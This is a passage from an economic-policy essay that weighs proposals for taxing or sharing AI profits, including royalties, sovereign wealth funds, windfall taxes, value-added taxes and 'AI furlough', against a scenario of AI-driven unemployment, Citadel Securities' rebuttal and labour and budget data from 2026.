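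Alaska's five-year average solves part of the problem with falling share prices. If a fund with a steady value suddenly lost 38%, the average would drop by less than 8% in the first year. Norway does not average its fund's value this way, and Blöchliger, writing for the OECD, reports a debate there about whether the budget now depends too heavily on an asset that could lose value suddenly.

Neither the Alaskan nor the Norwegian model would produce large payments quickly. If the US government saved the $5 billion from the AI royalty, as Alaska saves part of its oil money, and spent only 4% of the balance each year, the first year's savings would pay out $200 million, or 59 cents a person. Alaska created its fund in 1976 and Norway in 1990, so both have had decades to grow. A government facing 10% unemployment in 2028 would have to spend the royalties as they arrived, which would make the policy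 an ordinary tax that funds transfers.

### How far AI resembles oil

Norway could claim oil money because it owned the oil. Its energy minister, Terje Aasland, said that petroleum resources belong to the Norwegian people (Norwegian Ministry of Energy, *Revised national budget 2026*, 2026). Alaska's royalties rest on a similar claim to minerals on state land. In a newsletter on a possible US fund, Morin (2026) points out that the federal government owns no equivalent resource in AI. Private investors paid for the data centres and own the models.

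The usual answer is that AI companies rely on human knowledge, which the public does own. The tax lawyer Leahey, writing for Bloomberg, compares this knowledge to an oil deposit, because models get their value from books, articles, art and other human work. This is a decent argument for sharing the proceeds, but the comparison with oil is loose. Particular people and companies own the copyright in much of that material, and many of them aren't American. Alaska also saves oil money partly because each barrel it sells leaves less for later generations, but training a model doesn't use up the knowledge it learns from.

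Leahey proposes taxing each of a model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and putting the proceeds into a sovereign wealth fund. Leahey expects a rate of millionths or billionths of a penny per parameter to raise tens or hundreds of millions of dollars from each large model, but the arithmetic is wrong. A tax of a millionth of a penny per parameter would raise $10,000 from a model with a trillion parameters. Raising $10 million from that model would take a thousandth of a penny per parameter, a thousand times the highest rate suggested.

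AI also differs from oil in two practical ways. First, an AI company can run its models in another country, while an oil field can't be moved. Second, oil has long produced profits well above what investors need to keep drilling, and AI's profits are less certain. Norway cites oil's high profits as the reason for its high petroleum tax, which Norwegian Petroleum's *The petroleum tax system* contrasts with an ordinary company rate of 22%. Prospect observes that OpenAI and Anthropic have struggled to make money, although Anthropic declared a profit for the second quarter of 2026. If competition keeps pushing prices down, customers will get most of the benefit, leaving little surplus for the state to claim.

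AI has one advantage over oil as a source of public income. A stake in AI companies could act as insurance, because it would gain value if AI replaced many workers and the companies kept the resulting profits. If AI disappointed, the stake would pay little, but fewer people would need the money. This is the best argument for the ownership half of Citrini's proposed act. The royalty would also grow with AI, but it wouldn't capture profits that rise faster than sales.

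### A fee on every generated word

An earlier American proposal used only the royalty half. In *The AI Dividend*, the technologists Raghavan and Schneier (2023) suggested a licence fee on text, images and other material generated by AI trained on public data. Companies with revenue above $10 million a year would pay the fee monthly to the Commerce Department, which would divide the money equally among all American adults every quarter. Foreign companies of any size would pay, so that a large American firm couldn't avoid the fee through a shell company abroad. The first payment would arrive as a paper cheque so that people noticed it.

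The reasoning differs from Citrini's. Raghavan and Schneier want to pay people for the use of their data, and they say the policy is not a remedy for harm. Everyone would therefore get the same amount, including people whose jobs AI had not affected. They chose equal shares because nobody can tell whose writing contributed to a particular answer, and paying by the word would encourage people to produce rubbish.

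The fee would start at $0.001 a word. *The AI Dividend*, the Schneier on Security essay that presented the plan, estimated that this would pay each person a couple of hundred dollars a year. To raise $200 a person at that rate, AI would have to generate 200,000 words per American a year, or about 550 a day.

A fee of a tenth of a cent per word is far more than the cost of generating the word. One reader of the essay calculated that it would make an OpenAI model of the time about 350 times as expensive for developers. Raghavan and Schneier respond to concerns about cost by saying that a fee of 100 times the cost of generating text would still be affordable for most uses. That is plausible for someone willing to pay 50 cents for a 500-word letter.

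The per-word fee fails for the agents in Citrini's scenario, which do most of their work without a person reading every word. If only a tenth of the median American's 400,000 daily tokens were newly generated text, at three-quarters of a word per token, the fee would be $30 a day. All 400,000 tokens would cost 40 cents at $1 per million. If usage stayed the same, the fee would bring in about $11,000 a person each year, far more than the couple of hundred dollars that Raghavan and Schneier had in mind. But people and companies would stop using most of these agents. A royalty set as a percentage of sales would avoid this problem.

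Several readers also asked why only Americans should benefit when the training data came from all over the world. Raghavan and Schneier reply that the fee would apply only to AI used in the United States and that other countries could charge their own. That works for countries where people use a lot of AI but does little for a poor country whose writers contributed data and whose citizens buy few AI services.

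### The state as owner and regulator

A government that owns part of an industry profits when it regulates that industry lightly. Prospect sees this as one of the major dangers of sovereign wealth funds and points to Norway, which still licenses new oil and gas projects in the Arctic. Norway's finance ministry sets the fund's investment strategy, the central bank manages the money, and a separate company, Petoro, looks after the state's stakes in the fields. This division may stop ministers from picking shares for political reasons, but it doesn't remove the treasury's interest in oil revenue.

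But the treasury would have a financial interest in AI under any of these schemes. The federal government already takes 21 cents of each extra dollar of taxable company profit. A 5% stake would raise its total share to about 25 cents and change its incentives modestly, while a 50% stake would raise it to about 60 cents and make the worry much more serious. A royalty would create a similar interest in high sales. A stake also has a price that reacts at once. If a new safety rule cut the value of AI shares by 10%, a $1 trillion stake would lose $100 billion, and voters who expected a dividend might blame the regulator.

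Voting shares raise a different problem because a government could use them to press a company to favour the government's friends or change its models' outputs. Trump, who ordered officials in 2025 to plan a national wealth fund, speculated about using it to buy TikTok. According to Prospect, his administration has also taken holdings in Intel and US Steel. Congress could require non-voting shares, but the public would then have no more say over safety or layoffs than it has now.

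Prospect also doubts that the shares would be worth having. It describes how the chip maker Nvidia invested $100 billion in OpenAI, which committed to spend the money on Nvidia's chips. Such deals make it hard to tell how much outside demand there is. If the government got its shares for nothing, it could lose no more than their value, but households that relied on the dividend would still lose income.

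The government would find it hard to get the shares for nothing. Economists on the left and right have warned that a government in deficit would have to borrow to build a fund. If it borrowed $1 trillion at 4% to buy a stake that paid 4%, the $40 billion of annual interest would use up the whole payout. The alternatives are to take the shares by law, as a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would, or to accept them as a donation, an idea Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) links to OpenAI. Taking them by law would avoid the debt but cost existing shareholders, including people with pension savings. Investors who feared a repeat would also demand higher returns before funding new data centres.

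Selling the stake gradually and buying shares in many other companies would reduce the investment risk and the conflict of interest. Free Malaysia Today's *Norway’s sovereign wealth fund says it earned US$103bil in Q3* (2025) reports that Norway's fund invests in more than 8,500 companies. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Key figures* puts the fund's average return at 4.3% a year after inflation and costs between 1998 and 2025, so a 4% payout from a similar fund is at least plausible. But the more the government diversified, the less its fund would gain if AI companies grew rich at the expense of everyone else, which is the outcome households would most need it to insure them against.

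## Alap Shah's call for a tax on windfall gains from AI

Two days after the scenario appeared, Shah said in a Bloomberg TV interview that governments should consider taxing incremental or windfall gains from AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026). This tax would differ from both laws imagined in the scenario. Without such a tax, Shah argued, rising unemployment would cut consumer spending, and the United States would probably be among the countries worst affected.

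Shah also sketched a case in which employers cut 5% of white-collar workers within 18 months, or by August 2027. Citrini counts half of US employment as white-collar, so 5% would be about four million people. If none of them found other work, unemployment would rise from a little above 4% to between 6% and 7%, well below the scenario's 10.2%. Taipei Times reports that Shah expects the effects to appear fastest in the United States because firms can dismiss people more easily there. Shah also pointed to China, where automated companies can do more with fewer people and often choose not to hire. Payments to displaced workers would be a harder remedy to apply there, since graduates who are never hired have not lost a job.

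Business Today reported Shah's remarks alongside a warning from Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In New Delhi, Georgieva compared AI to "a tsunami hitting the labor market" and said it would affect 40% of jobs worldwide and 60% in advanced economies. Those figures include jobs that AI improves as well as jobs it replaces. Georgieva said that total employment had risen in the areas the IMF studied, but that the growth came from low-paid work, while middle-income jobs lost ground and entry-level jobs disappeared. This is closer to the scenario's product manager who ends up driving for Uber than to mass unemployment. Georgieva recommended better education and stronger safety nets but did not say how governments would pay for them.

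### Shah's own investments

Shah runs Lotus Technology Management, a fund that bets on some shares and against others. In the same interview, Shah said Lotus owned "a lot of semiconductors" and held short positions, which gain when share prices fall, against businesses it expected AI to disrupt. Lotus therefore stood to gain if the memo frightened investors away from those businesses. Taipei Times reports that a fund of software shares fell 4.8% in the selloff, while three large Asian chip makers each rose more than 2.5% the next day. Shah said the market reaction was larger than expected.

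This interest is a good reason to check the memo's figures and to ask whether it presents the most frightening version of events. But it doesn't make the argument wrong, because whether layoffs lead to more layoffs depends on how firms hire and households spend, not on Lotus's holdings.

The positions don't show that Shah believed the whole scenario either. A short position in a software company pays off if a cheaper AI rival takes its customers, even in an economy with full employment. The proposed tax on windfall gains from AI also runs against part of Shah's interest, because it could make Lotus's chip shares less valuable.

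### Profit above a normal return

A windfall tax applies only to profit above what investors would ordinarily expect on their money. If P is profit, K is the capital invested, r is the normal rate of return and t is the tax rate, then:

Tax = t × (P − r × K), or zero if P is less than r × K

Suppose a company has $100 billion invested and the normal return is 8%. The first $8 billion of profit is exempt, so the company owes nothing if it makes $5 billion. If it makes $30 billion, the windfall is $22 billion, and a 50% tax takes $11 billion.

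That company would owe a royalty or a tax on inference in both cases. A 5% public stake would entitle the public to $1.5 billion of the larger profit and $0.25 billion of the smaller one. The windfall tax collects far more in a very good year and nothing in a mediocre one, and it does not change who owns the company.

In principle, a windfall tax also discourages investment less than a tax on inference. If the normal return is 8%, a company will still go ahead with a project that earns 9% before the windfall tax and 8.5% after it. A tax on inference could stop the same project by raising its costs.

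Paying $40,000 a year to each of the four million workers in Shah's example would cost $160 billion. To cover that at a 50% rate, the government would have to tax $320 billion of windfall profit a year, the combined windfall of about fifteen companies like the one above.

### Developers that spend more than they earn

Some AI developers have struggled to make any profit, and a windfall tax collects nothing from a company that makes a loss. It may also collect nothing for some time after the losses end. Suppose a developer with $100 billion invested loses $10 billion a year for two years, falling $18 billion short of a normal profit each year. It then earns $30 billion a year. If the law lets it set the earlier shortfalls against later windfalls, the combined $36 billion offsets all of the third year's $22 billion windfall and $14 billion of the fourth year's. The government collects nothing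 until the fourth year, when it receives $4 billion, and by then many displaced workers would have used up their savings.

Refusing that relief would bring in the revenue sooner but make risky projects less attractive. For example, a $100 billion investment with an even chance of a $30 billion profit or a $10 billion loss earns $10 billion on average, which is better than the normal $8 billion. A 50% tax without relief would cut the profit to $19 billion and leave the loss unchanged, so the average would fall to $4.5 billion and investors would put their money elsewhere.

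The large technology companies that build data centres have a different problem. Many are profitable, but Econbrowser's *The Sustainability of AI Investment amidst High Interest Rates* notes that their investment now exceeds their cash flow, so they have to borrow. A company that earns $30 billion and wants to spend $50 billion must already borrow $20 billion. An $11 billion tax bill would raise that to $31 billion. If lenders charged more for the extra debt, the company might build less, even though a marginal project would still earn an above-normal return after the tax.

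Congress could instead let companies deduct new investment from their windfall in the year they make it. That would ease the strain, but it would defeat the tax's purpose in the scenario, where companies immediately reinvest their record profits in computing power. A company that reinvested its whole $30 billion would owe nothing until it cut back its investment. Exempting a normal return each year is the better design for a government that needs money during the boom.

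### What counts as normal

The choice of normal return matters almost as much as the tax rate. In the example, a normal return of 5% would raise the bill from $11 billion to $12.5 billion, while 12% would lower it to $9 billion. Backers of a start-up might reasonably ask for 20%, because most start-ups fail and the few successes have to cover the losses. At 20%, the bill would be $5 billion. Using the same normal return for every company would therefore be generous to a safe data-centre landlord and harsh on a new AI developer.

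Officials would also have to decide how to measure a company's capital. Accountants record chips and buildings as assets, but they usually treat research as an expense. Suppose our company had spent $80 billion of its $100 billion on research. Its books would show only $20 billion of capital, so its normal profit would be $1.6 billion. The tax would rise to $14.2 billion, even though investors had put in the same amount. Using the company's market value would cause the opposite error. If investors valued it at $1 trillion because they expected huge profits, a normal return would be $80 billion and there would be no windfall to tax.

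Shah's other word, "incremental", suggests a comparison with profits before AI. This avoids measuring capital, but it favours companies that were already very profitable. A company whose profits rose from $25 billion to $30 billion would pay tax on $5 billion, while a new company earning $30 billion would pay tax on all of it unless Congress also exempted a normal return on its capital.

### Where the gains would appear

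The company in the scenario that cuts its wage bill by $30 million and spends $15 million more on AI adds $15 million to its profit, if its sales hold up. If it has $300 million invested and used to earn $10 million, its profit is now $25 million. That is $1 million above the normal $24 million, so it owes $500,000 in tax, one-sixtieth of the wages its workers have lost.

Many firms in the scenario would owe nothing under Shah's tax, because they lay people off to protect profits that are already falling. If competition then forces them to cut prices, their customers get the savings and no company has a windfall to tax. This is a serious weakness in the proposal, because layoffs can happen without the high profits the tax depends on.

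Other gains would go to the suppliers. Business Today reports that Shah expects chip makers, data centres and AI developers to benefit most. Citrini Research likewise imagines Taiwan and South Korea doing very well while America struggles. A tax on AI developers alone would miss the chip makers. The United States could tax Nvidia's windfall, but it would have much more trouble taxing profits that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company or South Korea's SK Hynix earn at home.

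Taxing windfalls in every industry would capture more of the gains from AI, but also windfalls unrelated to AI, such as an oil company's profit from a sudden rise in prices. Taxing only the gains from AI would require officials to determine, for example, how much of a bank's higher profit came from AI and how much from interest rates.

Some of the largest gains may appear in share prices long before profits. If a founder's stake rises from $1 billion to $10 billion while the company makes losses, a windfall tax on profit collects nothing. According to TaxProf Blog's *Taxing AI* (2026), the tax scholar Harpaz would raise capital gains rates on sales of stakes in AI-intensive firms, and would consider a broad consumption tax later if the labour share declined. The higher rate would apply to the founder's $9 billion gain, but only when the founder sold.

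Poleg, in *How to Tax AI Profits*, would put part of the windfall into a long-term fund, possibly by reserving some of the revenue from existing taxes on capital gains and companies. Reserving existing revenue avoids the need to define a normal return, but it raises no new money, and the government in the scenario is already short of revenue for its other spending. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* doubts that any tax aimed specifically at AI would do as much as its supporters hope, and favours stronger taxes on capital income in general. This broader approach seems sounder because the gains could spread widely, although it would also tax ordinary returns that a windfall tax spares.

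### The American Prosperity Compact

Shah set out a fuller plan in a companion essay on Substack about a month after the first. Reletter's newsletter listing, *Alap Shah*, says the opening essay covers Shah's experience building with AI agents and the risk to cognitive work. The third part of the series proposed an "American Prosperity Compact", which differed somewhat from the tax Shah called for in the interview. *The Compact Is the Cage*, by a critic writing as annode, describes a corporate value-added tax and a "displacement tax" that rises as a company replaces workers with AI. The money would support displaced workers and an AI dividend fund that pays every American. The plan also includes automatic triggers for government support, looser occupational licensing and more energy construction.

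Value added is a company's sales minus what it buys from other firms, so it includes both wages and profit. Suppose a company has $100 million in sales, buys $40 million of supplies, pays $50 million in wages and keeps $10 million as profit. Its value added is $60 million. If it replaces $30 million of wages with $15 million of AI services, its value added falls to $45 million, but the other $15 million appears in the AI supplier's sales. An ordinary value-added tax would still apply to the whole $60 million if that supplier and the firms it buys from also paid it. A payroll tax would apply to only $20 million of wages, down from $50 million. A value-added tax therefore addresses the scenario's budget problem better than a windfall tax does, because its revenue doesn't depend on anyone earning an unusual profit.

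The displacement tax would miss some companies that use AI in place of workers, as Shah's own remarks about China show. A company that automates by not hiring has no layoffs to report, and a start-up that runs on AI agents from its first day never had workers to replace.

Annode thinks the taxes would drive capital abroad and burden small firms, which can't afford tax departments. Shah accepts that the plan needs stronger international coordination but argues that moderately higher rates would not deter much investment when the opportunities are so large. Relocation is a greater threat to a tax on profits than to a value-added tax on sales to American customers, because a company can shift profits abroad by paying a foreign subsidiary to use models the subsidiary owns. Annode is right that the paperwork would burden small firms, but Congress could exempt those below a certain revenue.

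Shah later predicted in a podcast interview that such measures would become politically necessary as the labour share fell. Hidden Forces' *Why History Can’t Prepare Us for What’s Coming* summarises his forecast that both main US parties will move left on redistribution while remaining divided over culture. James van Geelen also discussed the scenario on the podcast Odd Lots, according to StationLM's *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario*, but the detailed policy plan is Shah's.

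### Kaminska's AI furlough

Two days after Shah's interview, the journalist Izabella Kaminska proposed making employers compensate workers directly. In *The world needs AI-furlough to save middle classes*, Kaminska (2026) wrote that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody whether or not they work, though the easy answer, would weaken the link between contribution and reward, make taxpayers bear the cost of companies' bad investments, and take away people's sense of agency and purpose. Annode objects to Shah's dividend fund on similar grounds.

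Kaminska would instead require a company that replaces a worker with AI to give that worker shares. The size of the grant would depend on the worker's old salary and the productivity gain from the replacement. The worker could live on the dividends or sell the shares to pay for retraining. Kaminska calls this "AI furlough", after the pandemic schemes in which governments helped pay workers whose employers had no work for them. The name is a little misleading, because these workers would lose their jobs and the shares would be closer to severance pay.

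The company would issue new shares, diluting the existing ones. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has 100 million shares at $100 each and gives 5 million new shares to displaced workers. If nothing else changes, each share falls to about $95. If AI raises the company's value to $11 billion, each share is worth about $105, so the old shareholders still gain. Kaminska wants the dilution to discourage automation that only cuts payroll.

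Replacing the full $180,000 salary of the scenario's product manager this way would take $4.5 million of shares paying a 4% annual dividend. The employer would save only $177,600 a year by using a $2,400-a-year AI agent instead, so it would have no reason to switch. If the dividends replaced half the salary, the worker would receive $90,000 a year and the company would keep almost as much. That could be a reasonable bargain at a successful company, but shares in a failing one might soon be worthless, and Kaminska accepts that workers would benefit only while their old employer stayed solvent. A windfall tax could use money from other companies to support workers whose old employer failed.

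Kaminska's rule would depend on whether AI had replaced labour inside a firm, whatever the worker's employment status. That might cover some contractors, but genuinely self-employed people would receive nothing, because Kaminska thinks they gain from AI directly. A freelance translator whose clients have switched to AI probably does not. Public bodies have no shares to give, so Kaminska suggests linking support for their former staff to improvements in services and perhaps to years worked. Employers would also have an incentive to blame layoffs on weak sales rather than AI. The unhired graduates Shah mentions would again get nothing.

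The furlough avoids a new cost to taxpayers, but it only partly answers Kaminska's own objection about purpose, since a former manager living on dividends may miss work as much as one living on a basic income. The Sling's *A Progressive Platform for Confronting the AI Threat to Jobs* combines severance with the other approaches, calling for companies to compensate the workers they lay off and for the government to tax excess profits and provide jobs.

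## Citadel Securities' rebuttal and whether the budget emergency would arise

The measures described so far are meant for a country where AI has put large numbers of well-paid people out of work. Without those job losses, the case for emergency laws mostly disappears, although some people would still want a public share of AI's profits. Citadel Securities' *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026), a note that Frank Flight wrote two days after the memo appeared, argues that job losses on that scale won't happen.

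### Jobs and the pace of adoption

Flight began with the labour market of early 2026. Unemployment was 4.28%, and job postings for software engineers on the recruitment site Indeed were 11% higher than a year earlier. Companies were investing about $650 billion in AI, or 2% of GDP, and builders were hiring to put up data centres. The scenario's layoffs begin in early 2026, so these figures are evidence against its first step. However, they are weak evidence about 2028, and job postings do not measure actual hiring.

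Flight also used a St. Louis Fed survey of how often working-age adults use generative AI. He reasoned that daily use at work would be accelerating if AI were about to replace many workers, but the survey showed it was roughly flat. The survey seems poorly suited to testing this. It counts people who use AI, so a company that replaces ten clerks with AI agents loses ten possible users and may gain none. The amount of work that models do would be a better measure. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

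Flight argued that even if AI helps to improve itself, businesses won't adopt it at the same accelerating pace. New technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, because reorganising a firm is expensive and the last firms to adopt gain the least. This is a good reason to expect a slower crisis than Citrini's. But an S-curve can level off at any height, and adoption could stop far short of full automation and still produce the scenario's unemployment rate, which requires AI to put about 6% of the labour force out of work.

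### Scarce chips as a limit

Replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power than the world now uses. Flight expects the price of computing power to rise with demand until AI costs more than a person for some tasks, and firms would keep people for those tasks. The investor Gavin Baker made a similar objection. He estimated that anything like the scenario would need 1,000 times as much computing power as existed in early 2026, and thought that shortages of electricity and chips would slow it down considerably.

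Prices soon moved in the direction Flight described. Tunguz (2026), in *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*, reported in April that the price of renting one Nvidia Blackwell chip had risen 48% in 60 days, to $4.08 an hour, and that Bank of America expected shortages through 2029.

At the scenario's prices, though, a 48% rise would only take the agent from $200 to $296 a month, while the product manager it replaces costs $15,000. The agent's price would have to rise 75-fold to match the manager's cost. Employers who want to replace expensive staff can also outbid other users for scarce chips, so a shortage would protect low-paid workers more than the professionals in Citrini's scenario. But this argument relies on the $200 price, which Citrini made up, and an agent that can do a manager's whole job may need much more computing than $200 would buy.

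Baker's objection concerns capacity, since a chip can run only so many agents at any price. But capacity grows, and if new chips and more efficient models together raised it fourfold each year, a thousandfold increase would take five years. The scenario would then arrive in about 2031 instead of 2028. The delay would help by giving Congress more time to write laws and workers more time to change careers, but it would not remove the problem.

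A chip shortage would also force chip owners to absorb most of the scenario's tax on running AI, because when every chip is in use, customers are already paying as much as they are willing to.

### Whether spending would collapse

Flight's main economic argument is that AI lowers the cost of producing things, so either prices fall and people can afford more, or profits rise and companies can invest more. Because consumers, companies that invest, the government or foreigners must buy whatever the economy produces, output can't keep rising while total demand collapses.

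This is correct, but the accounting rule also holds in a slump, when spending equals output at a lower level. The scenario's economy is in recession from 2027.

The argument depends on whether the people who receive the extra profits would spend as much as the workers who lost the wages. Flight accepts that owners of capital spend less of each extra dollar, but points out that they still spend some of it. Suppose workers would have spent 90% of the $3 trillion a year that moves to owners in the scenario, and owners spend 40%. Consumption then falls by $1.5 trillion, and investment has to rise by the same amount to fill the gap. That is more than twice the $650 billion that companies were investing in AI in early 2026, and money spent on Taiwanese or Korean chips would not support American output. Lower interest rates and cheaper goods would help, so a collapse is far from certain, but accounting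 alone doesn't rule it out.

A middle possibility is that the economy grows while most workers gain little. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, the analyst Paul Kedrosky raised this possibility with the Financial Times columnist Robert Armstrong. The economist Robert Allen gave the name "Engels' pause" to a period in the late 18th and early 19th centuries when Britain's output per person rose but wages stagnated. Allen thinks a similar pause began in the United States and Britain in the early 1970s. In such a pause, demand would hold up, as Flight argues, but the tax base would still shift from wages to profits, so much of Citrini's argument about the budget could hold even without the crash.

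Flight's last arguments come from history. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that rising productivity would cut the working week to 15 hours by the early 21st century. Instead, people bought more and better things, and kept working to make them. Flight also argues that Microsoft Office helped office workers rather than replacing them. Both examples come from periods when new products and tools still needed people, whereas the AI agents in the scenario don't. If AI also made the new things people wanted, demand for those things would create few jobs.

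Other precedents are less comforting. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) cites a study of American telephone operators, whose work passed to mechanical switches. The economy didn't collapse, but ten years later the former operators tended to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work.

### A forecast that assumes the government will act

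Flight argues that demand would suffer a lasting collapse only if adoption sped up sharply, AI replaced nearly all labour, little of the profit went into investment, computing power grew without limit, and there was "no fiscal response". Flight expects democracies facing mass displacement of workers to change their regulations and budgets to prevent the worst outcomes.

Flight's forecast of no collapse therefore depends partly on governments responding, so it isn't evidence that the country doesn't need a response. A member of Congress who voted against help for displaced workers because Citadel Securities expected no collapse would be removing one of the reasons for that forecast.

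Flight doesn't claim that it does. The other arguments could support waiting, because if adoption is slow or chips stay scarce, the economy might avoid a collapse without any new law. Flight doesn't say how large a response would be enough. Unemployment benefit and progressive income taxes already respond to some extent in every recession, so the condition that there be no response at all could hardly be met. The condition that AI replace nearly all labour is also much stricter than Citrini's story requires. American unemployment reached 10% in 2009, when machines had replaced far less work than that.

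### AI in the long-term federal budget

Dynan and colleagues, one of whom used to run the CBO, tested the budget question more directly. They took the CBO's projection for the next 30 years, in which federal debt rises from 101% of GDP to 175%, and worked out how faster growth from AI would affect it if Congress didn't change the law. They modelled that growth through total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. They considered four cases and didn't attach probabilities to them.

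| Case | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who receives the extra income | Federal debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared growth | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136% of GDP |
| Unequal growth | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | 126% of GDP |
| Job losses, with new jobs | 0.5 points | 2% | The richest fifth | 126% of GDP |
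| Capital takes all the gains | 1 point | 6% | Capital owners in the richest fifth | 126% of GDP |

AI improves the budget in all four cases. Debt still rises, but by much less than the CBO projects. Inequality helps the budget a little, because the richest fifth pay an average of 25.9% of their income in federal tax, compared with 20.6% for all households.

A shift from labour to capital does the opposite, as Citrini says it would. Dynan and colleagues assume that half of the new capital income comes from investments that earn only a normal return, and is taxed at about 10%. The other half comes from existing assets and unusually high profits, and is taxed at 28% (a 21% corporate tax, then 9% of what is left). They lower the 19% average to 15% to allow for evasion. If workers and owners in the richest fifth had shared the same extra income, debt would have fallen to 81% of GDP instead of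 reaching 126%. The lower tax on capital therefore adds 45 percentage points to the debt ratio over three decades.

So the study supports Citrini's mechanism but not its conclusion. The conclusions differ because the owners' gains in Citrini's scenario come largely out of workers' pay, while in the study's projections, people who keep their jobs earn what they would have earned without AI, and the extra profits come on top.

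The two also differ greatly in speed. In the case where capital takes all the gains, GDP is 21% higher after two decades than it would otherwise be. If total pay did not change, a labour share that started at 56% would then be about 46%, a level the scenario reaches in four years. Offsetting the 8% revenue loss in the earlier tax example would require an economy about 9% larger, which takes a decade even in this case. A 46% labour share and an economy 4% smaller than the CBO expected would together produce the scenario's 12% shortfall. That shortfall is therefore plausible within the scenario if income shifts very fast and a recession comes with it.

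Dynan and colleagues can't say whether that would happen. They note that giving more income to people who save a lot could leave the economy short of demand, but they don't pursue the point, and they set aside the immediate effects of AI. Their estimate also omits most of the cost of supporting people who lose their jobs.

Their optimistic figures also warrant some caution. In the shared-growth case, 30 of the 39 points of debt reduction come from spending that grows more slowly than GDP, and only two from higher revenue. Pensions already being paid rise with prices, not wages, and in the projections, defence and many other programmes shrink relative to the economy. Congress has usually kept such spending roughly in line with GDP, and if it did so again, much of the improvement would disappear.

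### Help that could start small

Dynan and colleagues list many possible responses and suggest starting now with some that would be useful whatever effect AI has. One is a modern version of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a lapsed programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade. It offered training and, for workers aged 50 and over, wage insurance. The insurance paid half the difference between the old wage and the new one for up to two years. If the new version had no age limit or cap, the former product manager who went from $180,000 to $45,000 would receive $67,500 a year. Wage insurance would therefore cover a loss that unemployment benefit does not. Research found that the old programme raised employment and earnings in the short run.

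A universal basic income would cost far more. Paying everyone $15,000 a year would cost over $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest.

They also suggest triggers, which are laws that Congress passes in advance but that take effect only if, for example, unemployment stays above a set level or capital's share of income rises past a threshold. This would suit a Congress that can't decide between Citrini and Citadel Securities. If Flight is right, the unemployment trigger is never met and the law costs very little. If Citrini is right, help arrives without a long debate in the middle of a crisis, when the owners of AI may have more political power than they do now. The choice of trigger matters a lot because unemployment and the labour share moved very differently in 2026.

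### Jobs, pay and tax receipts in late 2026

Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Among people with a bachelor's degree or higher, it fell from 2.9% to 2.4%. The scenario's displacement spiral should have pushed both figures up by now, so their fall is the clearest evidence against its timetable.

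Unemployment fell partly because the labour force had shrunk by a million people in a year, as Rainey (2026) points out in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The share of adults working or looking for work dropped from 62.5% to 61.8%. If it had stayed at 62.5% and all the extra people had been looking for jobs, unemployment would have been about 5.1%. That is an upper limit, since some of them will have retired, and it is still only half the scenario's figure. One economist quoted by Rainey called the November jobs report "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wanted work had it, even though employers had cut 6,000 jobs that month.

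A low unemployment rate also can't show whether professionals are moving into worse jobs, as they do in Citrini's scenario, because a former manager who drives for Uber counts as employed.

Office work does show signs of trouble. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that helps workers adapt to AI. The country had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that employers were mostly hiring fewer people rather than laying them off.

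AI is only one possible cause of the decline. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree, and the decline began only months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have replaced staff with AI. Their best evidence that AI played a part comes from entry-level jobs. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of postings was 3% to 8% lower than usual in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed across the whole economy.

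Even if AI is slowing hiring, that is a weak trigger for the displacement spiral. A graduate who never gets an office job has no large salary to lose and no mortgage based on it, so spending doesn't drop as suddenly as it would after a layoff.

Citrini's case is stronger on the labour share. In the second quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up a record low of 52.8% of the output of US businesses outside farming, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The series goes back to 1947 (Nordqvist, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*, 2026). A broader measure, which compares pay and benefits with all income in the economy, fell to 49.6% in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the first year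 since 1929 in which workers received less than half of all income.

These figures support the direction of Citrini's scenario but don't show that AI is the cause, since by Citrini's own account labor's share had been falling since 1974. If the scenario's starting figure of 56% refers to the business measure, labor's share has fallen about three of the ten points the scenario imagines and would have to fall nearly seven more by mid-2028. A policy trigger tied to capital's share of income might already have been met, while one tied to unemployment would still be far from being met.

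Evidence for the productivity boom is mixed. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026), but by an ordinary 2.1% over the full year (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). Prices rose by about 3.7% over the year to November and hourly pay by 3.0%, so the average hour of work bought slightly less. In the scenario, demand and prices fall. A week before the rebuttal, Flight (2026) predicted in *Infl-AI-tion Risks* that AI investment, tariffs and lower immigration would push prices up, which fits 2026 better.

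The 3% rise in federal receipts by August roughly matched inflation or fell slightly short of it. Corporate taxes fell, probably in part because companies can deduct their heavy spending on chips immediately. The government is therefore already having trouble collecting taxes from capital, but it hasn't lost the wage taxes whose decline is central to Citrini's scenario. The scenario's 12% shortfall occurs in early 2028, so nobody can test it yet.

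## The Sanders bill and other plans for public stakes in AI companies

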